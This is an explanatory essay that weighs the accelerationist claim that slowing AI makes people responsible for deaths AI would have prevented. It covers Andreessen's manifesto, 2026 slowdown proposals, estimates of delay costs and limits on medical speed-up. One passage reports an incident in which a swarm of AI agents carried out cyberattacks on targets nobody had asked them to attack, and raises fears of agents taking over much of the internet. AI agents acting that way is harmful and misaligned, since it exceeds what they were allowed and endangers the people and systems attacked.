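# The claim that slowing AI makes people responsible for the deaths it fails to prevent

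## The claim and where it comes from

Some people who want artificial intelligence (AI) to develop quickly argue that anyone who slows it down is responsible for the deaths it would otherwise have prevented. They expect advanced AI to find cures and prevent accidents, so they believe that people will die if it arrives later. Some ask only that advocates of caution take these deaths into account, while the harshest critics accuse them of killing. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made that accusation famous in October 2023, when he called such deaths "a form of murder".

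A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI development. It may be a pause, which stops development for a time; a ban, which stops it with no set end date; or pacing, which limits its speed. An accelerationist believes AI should develop faster, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it.

Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to define the term. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he included scientific creativity among its abilities and expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every science. That expectation links AI to the death toll, because such a system would do the medical research.

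### The manifesto and its first readers

Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. It is a little over 5,000 words long, many of them in short declarations that begin "We believe". The passage on deaths is in the section headed "Intelligence", where he describes AI as a universal problem solver and says it can save lives "if we let it". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix. He then writes: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives ..."

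He then moves on to wages and productivity, without estimating the deaths or saying which slowdowns he means beyond "any". He names no murderer either, and elsewhere in the manifesto he insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He also promises to explain to people who hold those ideas that their fears are unwarranted, which is hard to reconcile with a literal charge of murder. A charitable reader could take "murder" as exaggeration and read the passage as a forceful reminder that delay does harm. But he does use the word, and some people sincerely hold the view it implies.

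Andreessen does not count the deaths that AI might cause. He lists "existential risk", the usual name for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, as one of the labels for a six-decade "demoralization campaign", alongside "tech ethics" and "risk management". His list also includes the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should stay on hold until someone has shown it to be safe. He blames that principle for holding back civilian nuclear power and for much needless suffering since.

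Andreessen wrote as a supporter of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose online movement whose members see rapid technological development, especially of AI, as the only way to save humanity. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* noted that he had the movement's acronym in his Twitter handle and linked to two of its anonymous leaders. One of them, @BasedBeffJezos, an account run by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, comes first in the manifesto's closing list of "patron saints". Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He justifies it with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that technological advances speed up further advances. If that is right, a one-year pause early in this process would delay every later advance by a year, including cures.

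Early reviewers mostly attacked the tone. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that Andreessen would have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself if he had stopped at the lives AI could save, but that his list of enemies spoiled it. 404 Media accused him of fighting a straw man and added that venture capitalists stand to gain the most if the market alone decides how AI develops. That may well be true, but an investor's financial interest doesn't refute any premise of his argument. The headline about "AI regulation" also shifted his target a little, because Andreessen wrote about deceleration. Some regulation doesn't slow anything, and his claim would also apply to a company that slows its own work when no law requires it to.

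A review in Fortune (2023) addressed the argument more directly, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The best-known proposal that year, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was for laboratories to pause training the most powerful general-purpose models. It would not have affected a medical imaging program. An accelerationist can reply that the general-purpose models are the ones that will do the research. The reviewer also asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end", a question that Andreessen's text does not answer.

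The manifesto also had admirers. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis was delighted to interview Andreessen and read the manifesto as a case for "substantive optimism" about what technology and growth can do for people's lives. By 2025 scholars were treating it as the standard statement of its camp. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose it to represent accelerationism in a comparison with texts from two other camps, one worried about extinction and the other about the present harms of AI. They found that Andreessen casts optimism as a moral duty and dismisses worries about inequality, ethics or precaution as ideological or irrational. The murder sentence similarly turns a disagreement about forecasts into a charge of guilt against anyone who expects less from AI or fears it more.

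### The argument in steps

Andreessen asserts his conclusion without arguing for it, but the steps are easy to supply.

1. Advanced AI would prevent deaths that will otherwise happen.
2. A slowdown postpones the day when it does so.
3. Therefore, if there is a slowdown, some people die who would have lived without it.
4. Whoever knowingly brings about such deaths is morally responsible for them.
5. That responsibility is the kind a killer bears, and nothing about the slowdown justifies or excuses it.

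Steps 1 and 2 are predictions. Step 3 follows from them and is a counterfactual claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In an invented example, a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and AI would lead to a cure in 2032 without a slowdown and in 2034 with one. The slowdown then adds a million deaths. If there is only a 40 per cent chance that the slowdown delays the cure at all, the expected number of added deaths is a million multiplied by that probability, or 400,000. Any serious version of the argument has to use this method.

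These steps can support three claims of different strength, and people who argue about slowing AI often switch between them. The **cost claim** is that slowing AI loses lives and that this loss must be weighed. It needs steps 1 to 3 and the premise that deaths matter, which hardly anyone disputes. It does not imply that a slowdown is wrong, since someone can accept it and still support a pause, believing that the pause will save more lives than it loses.

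The **responsibility claim** adds step 4: those who slow AI are morally responsible for the deaths that a delay adds. The difficulty is whether slowing AI "brings about" those deaths. When a legislator votes for a ban, the disease still kills the patient, and the legislator has stopped someone else from building something that might have led to a cure. Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and preventing another person's rescue doesn't fit neatly into either category. The word "knowingly" also raises a problem, because a legislator who doubts that the cure was coming does not know that the vote will lead to more deaths, though he may know that it might.

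Only the **murder claim**, that slowing AI is morally equivalent to wrongfully killing the people it fails to save, needs step 5. Wrongfulness is a separate condition because killing can be justified, as in self-defence. Backers of a slowdown argue that it is justified because it makes a catastrophe less likely and so also prevents deaths. Whether this justification succeeds depends on how much danger fast development imposes on everybody, which steps 1 to 4 do not address. Philosophers call exposing other people to a chance of harm risk imposition, and it matters morally in its own right, whether or not the harm occurs. An accelerationist who calls a slowdown murder therefore has to show that the danger is small or that it does not count.

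Because the three claims build on one another, they fail in different ways. If AI would prevent few deaths, or if slowing it would not delay cures, all three lose their support. If doing harm differs morally from allowing it in the way most people suppose, the murder claim is doubtful but the cost claim is unaffected. No amount of evidence about cures can justify the move from step 3 to step 5.

The word "any" makes Andreessen's version of the claim easier to refute than it needs to be. If a three-month delay prevented an accident so alarming that governments would have halted AI research for a decade, the cures would arrive sooner with the delay than without it. An accelerationist could weaken the claim to "most slowdowns" and lose little, but would then have to look at each slowdown separately, which the manifesto's sentence is worded to make unnecessary.

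### An older argument about delay

Twenty years before the manifesto, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated what would be lost through delay on a far larger scale. It started from the premise that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population living happy lives across the reachable universe. Every year without that technology is a year in which those lives go unlived, and on plausible assumptions the loss is immense. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should nevertheless maximise the safety of technological development and care much less about its pace, though the loss might seem a reason to accelerate. By safety he meant the probability that humanity eventually colonises the universe at all.

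Suppose that a civilisation which survives its dangerous period lasts a billion years, and that each of those years is worth about the same. A ten-year delay then loses one part in a hundred million of the total value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, which is worth ten million years. On these assumptions, almost any delay is worth accepting if it makes survival even slightly more likely.

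Bostrom's earlier argument does not necessarily refute Andreessen's, because the two mostly concern different people. The lives in *Astronomical Waste* are overwhelmingly those of people who do not exist yet, and who never will if things go badly. Andreessen is concerned with people who are already alive, of whom well over 150,000 die every day. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On that view, most of the billion years drops out of the calculation, and a ten-year delay becomes a serious loss because people now alive have only decades left. Bostrom considered timing from the standpoint of existing people in a 2026 paper. An accelerationist can therefore take from *Astronomical Waste* the idea that delay causes loss, but has to reject or narrow its account of who counts to avoid its conclusion.

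### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In 2023 nobody with the power to slow AI much was proposing to do so. That changed in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes its models more capable. He is an awkward target for the accusation because he accepts its opening premise, that AI could prevent deaths, more fully than most of its critics do. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

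He asks for a slowdown anyway, for two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, he was shaken by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used that time to make the models behave as intended.

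If a delay of that length set medicine back by the same amount, it would harm patients in the position his father was in. Amodei therefore seems to accept that delay does harm but to think that safety outweighs it. His view of 2023 shows how much his case depends on what a delay achieves. He argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. On that view, a pause in 2023 would have done harm for almost no benefit, and Andreessen could readily agree with that judgment about 2023.

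Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf himself objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. Andreessen had faced a similar suspicion of self-interest when he argued against slowing AI, but the suspicion doesn't settle whether either man's argument is right.

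On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much blunter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the prohibitions and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

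Their definition of superintelligence is much wider than Bostrom's. A system qualifies if it can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, whereas Bostrom required it to vastly outperform the best human brains in almost every field. The ban would therefore cover many systems that might do useful medical research without far surpassing humans, so the claim about preventable deaths applies more strongly to this bill than to Amodei's plan.

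Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but reported support for it among people who build AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. If Scholz is right, the ban prevents far more deaths than it causes, and the charge of murder fails at step 5 even if every earlier step holds.

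Andreessen's firm has kept the manifesto in circulation. On 1 January 2026 it reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) conversation about the text. In April it published a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The page for that debate, a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also advertises an episode titled "The Case Against an AI Pause".

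Advocates of slowing AI disagree about how much to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed limiting speed with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.

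Others want an actual pause. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the alignment researcher, who argues that laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

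Lifland also estimated the delays that the milder measures would cause. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Andreessen's sentence covers all of these measures and Lifland's own proposal, but a delay of several years is hundreds of times longer than one of three days, so people could attribute many more deaths to it.

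## Counting the deaths that a delay would cost

Most estimates of the deaths from a delay start from the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, or 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes the daily figure among the harms of not having superintelligence. The yearly figure is almost certainly far too high as an estimate of the additional deaths from a one-year delay, because it assumes that AI would have saved everyone who died.

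### Who dies, and of what

Current data support the daily figure. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), an Our World in Data article kept up to date with United Nations (UN) figures, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. The UN projection for 2026 in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, is 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 8.3 billion, or about 64 million deaths. Estimates for 2023 are slightly lower, at 60 million in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) and 61 million in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), a World Health Organization fact sheet.

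Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, caused more deaths than any other single disease in 2023, at 9.5 million, or 16 per cent of the total. Stroke caused 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million, infections of the lower airways 2.7 million, and Alzheimer's disease and other dementias 2.1 million. All cancers together killed 10.4 million people, according to Naghavi and colleagues. On their figures, about three-quarters of all deaths come from noncommunicable diseases, most of which occur late in life.

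The causes that Andreessen listed in his manifesto account for few of the 62 million deaths. Road injuries killed 1.3 million people in 2023. Armed conflict and terrorism killed about 159,000, and friendly fire can account for only a small part of that. Pandemics are the exception. WHO estimates that COVID-19 directly killed 9.4 million people in 2021, but most years have no pandemic on that scale. To prevent anywhere near 62 million deaths, AI would have to prevent or cure the diseases of old age, and some people doubt that deaths from those diseases count as preventable.

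### Why the cost is an area between two curves

The raw count assumes that a year's delay costs a year's deaths. For that to be true, AI must eventually prevent every death there is, it must be certain to do so, and medicine must fall a full year behind for every year that AI does. If any of these assumptions is too strong, the cost is lower, so 62 million is best read as an upper bound. (In principle a delay could exceed it. A long pause might scatter research teams and hold medicine up for longer than the pause itself lasted.)

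A better estimate begins with the deaths that AI could prevent. Let A be the number of relevant deaths per year, such as all deaths or only those from cancer. Suppose that AI prevents none of them at first, and that the share it prevents then rises until it levels off at s. If we plot that share against time, a delay of d years shifts the whole curve d years to the right.

The lives lost are the area between the old curve and the new one, multiplied by A. At every height from zero up to s, the two curves are exactly d years apart, so the area between them is s × d however steep or gentle the climb. The delay therefore costs

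**A × s × d deaths.**

In an invented case, 62 million people die each year and AI prevents an extra tenth of those deaths every year from 2031, until it prevents half of them. A one-year delay has these effects:

| Year | Share prevented without the delay | Share prevented with it | Deaths the delay adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2031 | 10% | 0% | 6.2 million |
| 2032 | 20% | 10% | 6.2 million |
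| 2033 | 30% | 20% | 6.2 million |
| 2034 | 40% | 30% | 6.2 million |
| 2035 | 50% | 40% | 6.2 million |
| 2036 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If AI would prevent half of the 62 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would add 31 million deaths (62 million × 0.5 × 1). The total would be the same if the share of deaths prevented rose by only two percentage points a year, because the delay would then add 1.24 million deaths a year for 25 years.

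So even if cures spread slowly, a short delay would lead to the same total loss of life, only over more years. Cures probably will spread slowly. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients worldwide. Slow spread does change who dies because of a delay, since some of the children who would die of malaria in the 2040s because of a delay today have not been born yet.

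The derivation assumes that a delay moves the curve without changing its shape or final height. It also holds A constant, although the UN expects annual deaths to keep rising for decades as the world's population ages. A fixed A therefore understates the loss somewhat if the benefits are far off.

Ordinary medical progress also limits how many deaths a delay could add. According to WHO, deaths from HIV and AIDS fell by 62 per cent between 2000 and 2023, without advanced AI. If AI would find a cure in 2035 and human researchers would find the same one in 2050, a two-year delay to the AI would still add two years of deaths, but no delay, however long, could add more than fifteen. This limit makes little difference for a short slowdown but could matter a great deal for a permanent ban.

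### Adding the doubts

Two more numbers turn this into an estimate of expected deaths. Let q be the probability that AI delivers the medical benefit at all. Let k be the number of years by which medicine falls behind for each year that AI does. If AI is the only thing holding medicine back, k is 1, and if trials, factories and hospitals set the pace whatever AI does, it is close to 0. (Strictly, k should describe only the cases in which AI would deliver, since holding up a benefit that was never coming costs nothing.) The expected cost of a delay is then

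**A × s × q × k × d.**

If 62 million people die each year, AI has an even chance of eventually preventing half of those deaths, and each year of slower AI sets medicine back 0.3 years, then a one-year delay means 62 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 1, or 4.65 million, more expected deaths. The raw count of 62 million deaths a year is more than thirteen times as high.

These inputs are illustrative, so the result is not a finding. The formula multiplies its inputs, so halving any one halves the answer, and the inputs people know least about matter most. Demographers know A to within a few per cent, and forecasters can at least estimate d for a particular proposal. The other three, s, q and k, are much closer to guesses. If each could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the estimate for a one-year delay would range from 62,000 to 45 million deaths. Of the three, only k could be negative, if a slowdown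 averted a longer halt to research. The argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence about q and k.

Even so, modest inputs yield large numbers. If AI for medical research were delayed by the three and a half to five months that Lifland expects from a waiting period between models, the inputs above would give between 1.4 and 1.9 million expected deaths. The two or three days he expects from postponing a training run would give between 25,000 and 38,000. A supporter of either measure who finds these inputs reasonable has to believe that the added safety outweighs the expected deaths.

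### Barnett's billion

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, has made some of the most explicit estimates. He argues that setting major medical discoveries back by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. His estimate starts from a delay to medicine, so it does not depend on k. But a billion deaths in ten years is 100 million a year, well above the present rate, at which a billion deaths would take about sixteen years. His figure therefore requires assuming that AI would prevent nearly all deaths, that it is nearly certain to succeed, and that the lost decade falls later in the century, when more people die each year.

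Barnett set out his assumptions more fully in a second calculation, about a ten-year pause. He assumed 63 million deaths a year now and 74 million in 2035, and used an average of 68 million. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved all of these people, the pause would kill 680 million, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population. He pointed out that this exceeds the combined toll of both world wars, the Mongol conquests and several of the deadliest wars in Chinese history. In the formula's terms, he set s, q and k all to 1.

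Barnett compared the 8.3 per cent with the benefit of the pause, which he assumed would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. On his numbers, the pause adds far more to the average person's risk of death than it removes. But the result depends heavily on s, q and k, the three inputs he left at 1. If they multiply to less than about 0.12, the deaths from the pause fall below 1 per cent of the population and the comparison reverses. The inputs used earlier multiply to 0.075, which reduces his 680 million deaths to 51 million, or 0.6 per cent of the population. Raising k from 0.3 to 0.5 brings the deaths just above 1 per cent and restores his conclusion.

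The average also hides how unevenly the deaths are distributed. Barnett noted that a typical American man of 25 has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before he turns 45, which is roughly half the average of 8.3 per cent, over twice as many years. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more to gain from superintelligence arriving early than young and healthy people, who can wait longer.

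### Saved lives and added years

All of these figures count deaths that AI would "prevent", but a person whose life is saved still dies later. In a population with a steady number of births, a treatment that postponed every death by ten years would lower the annual death toll for about a decade, after which it would return to its old level. The formula therefore counts the people who die earlier because of the delay, but not how many years of life they lose.

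Demographers have worked on this problem for decades. In *Repeated Resuscitation*, Vaupel and Yashin (1987) modelled falling death rates as a series of rescues and asked how many times a person could expect to be saved. In *Revivorship and life lost to mortality*, Schmertmann examined the years that people would gain from a second, third or later chance at survival. An example from Vaupel shows that a death count misses how long people live after being saved. If 30 infants who would have died live for either one more year or three, the statistics for the year of the rescue are the same. Vaupel wrote in *Lifesaving, lifetimes and lifetables* that the immediate effect on such statistics depends on how many lives are saved, while the long-term effect also depends on how long they are saved for.

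In research on air pollution, Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020) warned in *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* that phrases such as "premature deaths" can mislead, because researchers cannot tell from mortality data alone how many deaths an exposure brought forward. Anyone looking back at an AI slowdown would have the same trouble, since a rise in the death rate could mean that many people lost a few months each or that fewer people lost decades.

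Counting life-years avoids treating those two cases alike. Naghavi and colleagues multiplied the deaths at each age by the number of years that a person of that age could expect to live under the lowest death rates found in any country. On that standard, the deaths of 2023 cost 1.81 billion years of life, or about 30 years each. The average varies a great deal by cause:

| Cause of death, 2023 | Deaths | Years of life lost | Years lost per death |
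|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 60.0 million | 1,809 million | 30 |
| Noncommunicable diseases | 44.8 million | 1,035 million | 23 |
| Cancers (part of the row above) | 10.4 million | 264 million | 25 |
| Road injuries | 1.3 million | 67 million | 50 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.1 million | 50 million | 45 |
| Malaria | 0.7 million | 49 million | 73 |

Cancers kill almost sixteen times as many people as malaria but take only about five times as many years of life. An AI that improved the treatment of childhood infections in poor countries could therefore do more good per death prevented than one that cured cancers in the elderly. The difference between counting deaths and counting years of life lost will probably matter more with time, because the UN projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17 per cent in 1995.

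If each of the 4.65 million people who die in the worked example would otherwise have lived another 30 years, the loss is about 140 million life-years. Thirty years may well be too high if AI only cures diseases one at a time, since an 85-year-old who survives cancer is still at high risk of dying from heart disease. If each rescue added five years on average, the loss would be about 23 million life-years.

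The number of life-years lost would be far larger if AI could stop people from aging. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that rejuvenation treatments could hold their annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Dividing 1 by that rate gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. On that assumption, the same 4.65 million deaths would mean 6.5 billion lost life-years, 280 times the estimate that assumes each rescue adds five years. Barnett relies on a milder assumption when he compares deaths from old age to deaths in war. He says the comparison holds if AI greatly lengthens human life.

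An accelerationist who uses the larger figure should also use a smaller q, because an AI that abolishes aging is much less likely than one that adds five years to the lives of cancer patients. Multiplying 1,400 years by the probability of a better cancer drug combines the gain from one forecast with the probability of another.

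## Whether slower AI would mean later cures

In the formula for expected deaths, k is the number of years medicine loses for each year AI loses. It is high if a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding medicine back, and low if the main obstacle is something else. A new treatment requires a hypothesis, laboratory tests, trials in patients, regulatory approval, manufacturing and delivery before it can prevent a death. AI already does some of this work very fast, but other steps involve waiting for cells to grow or for patients to recover or relapse, and a more capable model does not shorten those waits.

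### From a hypothesis to a patient

AI's clearest success has been in predicting the shapes of proteins, an early step in drug development. Drug designers want to know a protein's shape because it determines what can stick to the protein. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted structures for every protein in the human body, made with its AlphaFold system. Researchers had taken about 50 years to do half of that work by hand. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains that AlphaFold did so well because DeepMind could train it on a huge, clean collection of known structures, knew exactly what kind of answer it wanted, and could check the predictions with tools scientists already had. Cancer researchers have no such collection. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and the treatment for any of them could be anything from a small molecule to a therapy made of living cells.

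A good hypothesis must then be tested in a laboratory, where cells take time to divide and mice take time to breed. Measuring a cell's contents also kills it, as Transformer points out, so researchers who sample a tumour to learn why a drug stopped working cannot watch those cells evolve. AI can help here too, by choosing experiments and analysing the results. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology, where researchers make many small decisions from faint signals.

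Trials in patients come next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides them into three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) summarises:

| Phase | People in the trial | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
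| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the last column gives six or seven successes for every hundred drugs that enter trials. AI can reduce the paperwork and may pick drugs that are more likely to succeed. But researchers who want to know whether a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission for five years would still have to wait five years.

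Patients may not get a drug even after it is approved and manufactured. According to coverage collected in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026), antiviral drugs cure 95 per cent of the people who take them for hepatitis C, but about two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment. On those figures, the drugs cure only about a third of the people who need them. Poor access mainly lowers s, the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent.

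### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei makes the fullest case for a large k in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would analyse data and also direct experiments, either by controlling laboratory equipment or by telling people what to do. He predicts that such an AI would make 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

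Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve by itself. Cells and animals live at a fixed speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. The last two limits are human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei thinks the first three matter most in biology, and that human rules become important once trials start. He also expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell tests to replace slow animal experiments.

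Amodei bases his estimate of a tenfold speed-up on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, frequently in small projects that nobody thought promising. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks this suggests that ingenuity is scarce and that hundreds of similar discoveries are waiting to be made. Many do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them at once. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

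The CRISPR example is suggestive, but it is a success chosen in hindsight. Nobody knows how many equally promising ideas from the 1980s would have failed, or how many experiments it would have taken to distinguish those from the ones that would have worked.

Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to detect a benefit that small. As a rule, halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of patients needed. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial, and regulators can approve it sooner. He points to the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks that about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast to hold.

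He expects AI to make nearly all natural infectious diseases preventable or treatable, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also thinks reductions of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths are possible, and supports this by noting that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. But 50 to 100 years at that rate would reduce them by 64 to 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent reduction would take almost 150 years. His forecast for cancer therefore requires AI to deliver somewhat more than 50 to 100 years of progress at the current rate.

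Amodei's upper limit is still ten years, as it was in 2024. At that time he counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. His essay on pacing gives 5 to 10 years from September 2026. If powerful AI arrives in 2026, both forecasts point to some time between 2031 and 2036.

### How a speed-up turns into k

A forecast of faster research implies a value for k. Suppose that researchers without AI would need 30 years to cure a disease, and that powerful AI makes research ten times as fast. If the AI arrives now, the cure takes 3 years. If it arrives a year from now, researchers will already have done one year of the work, the AI will do the remaining 29 years of work in 2.9 years, and the cure will take 3.9 years in total. Delaying the AI by one year therefore delays the cure by 0.9 years.

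If advanced AI makes research m times as fast, the same reasoning gives k = 1 − 1/m. And if the AI that already exists makes research c times as fast, researchers finish more of the work during the delay, so that

**k = 1 − c/m.**

| Speed of research with advanced AI (m) | k if existing AI adds nothing (c = 1) | k if existing AI adds half again (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.90 | 0.85 |
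| 3 times | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times | 0.33 | 0 |

The value of 0.3 in the earlier worked example corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. With Amodei's tenfold speed-up and no help from existing AI, the expected deaths from a one-year delay rise from 4.65 million to about 14 million. Anyone who accepts his forecast should therefore expect many deaths from a delay, and he seems to.

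### What AI may be unable to hurry

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter. She denies that medicine is short of intelligence. Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, cites estimates that the time medical knowledge takes to double fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year stayed flat. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, about 20 per cent of patients survived for five years, and the figure she found 14 years later was 21.9 per cent.

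An accelerationist could use the first of these statistics to argue the opposite. If medical knowledge grows faster than any person can read it, researchers may well need more ability to make sense of it, which AI would add. Javorsky describes cancer mortality as largely flat, while Amodei says death rates are falling by 2 per cent a year. They may differ partly because they are counting different things, since a growing and aging population can keep the number of deaths level while the risk at each age falls. The risk at a given age is the better measure of medical progress.

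Her point about time is harder to answer. "You cannot speed up a pregnancy with more engineers," she writes, and she thinks the COVID-19 vaccines are a poor guide to other diseases. COVID-19 runs its course in about two weeks, so researchers can soon see who in a trial has caught it, while chronic diseases take decades. Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about drug development, similarly told Transformer that making a drug more likely to work does not speed up proving that it works.

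But a long trial does not by itself make k small. If AI finds a drug in 2030 and the trial takes six years, patients get it in 2036. If a slowdown postpones the discovery to 2031, they get it a year later, in 2037.

Waiting for results does lower k when a cure needs many rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before. Suppose that 10 of the 30 years in the earlier example are spent waiting for results that nobody can speed up. AI cuts the other 20 years to 2, so the cure takes 12 years. Research as a whole is then only 2.5 times as fast, and k falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

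A queue for trials lowers k further. If hospitals can complete 50 large trials a year and 200 promising drugs are already waiting, new candidates from AI join the end of a four-year queue. Postponing those candidates by a year doesn't change how busy the hospitals are or how many new drugs patients get, unless the AI's candidates are better than the ones ahead of them. Javorsky similarly says in the Center for Humane Technology's interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) that there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip. A queue seems a better reason to expect a small k than the length of any one trial.

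Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has more at stake than most sceptics because she carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She was 35 and had recently had her ovaries removed when she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic in June 2026. Amodei was once her mentor. She argues that AI does best where it can generate unlimited data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and coding. Data about cancer are finite and come from experiments and trials that can go only as fast as biology allows, and researchers may not experiment freely on patients. Most of the AI experts in a survey she advised also expected slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. She would still welcome more powerful AI if all it did was cure cancer, but its other effects make her prefer to wait.

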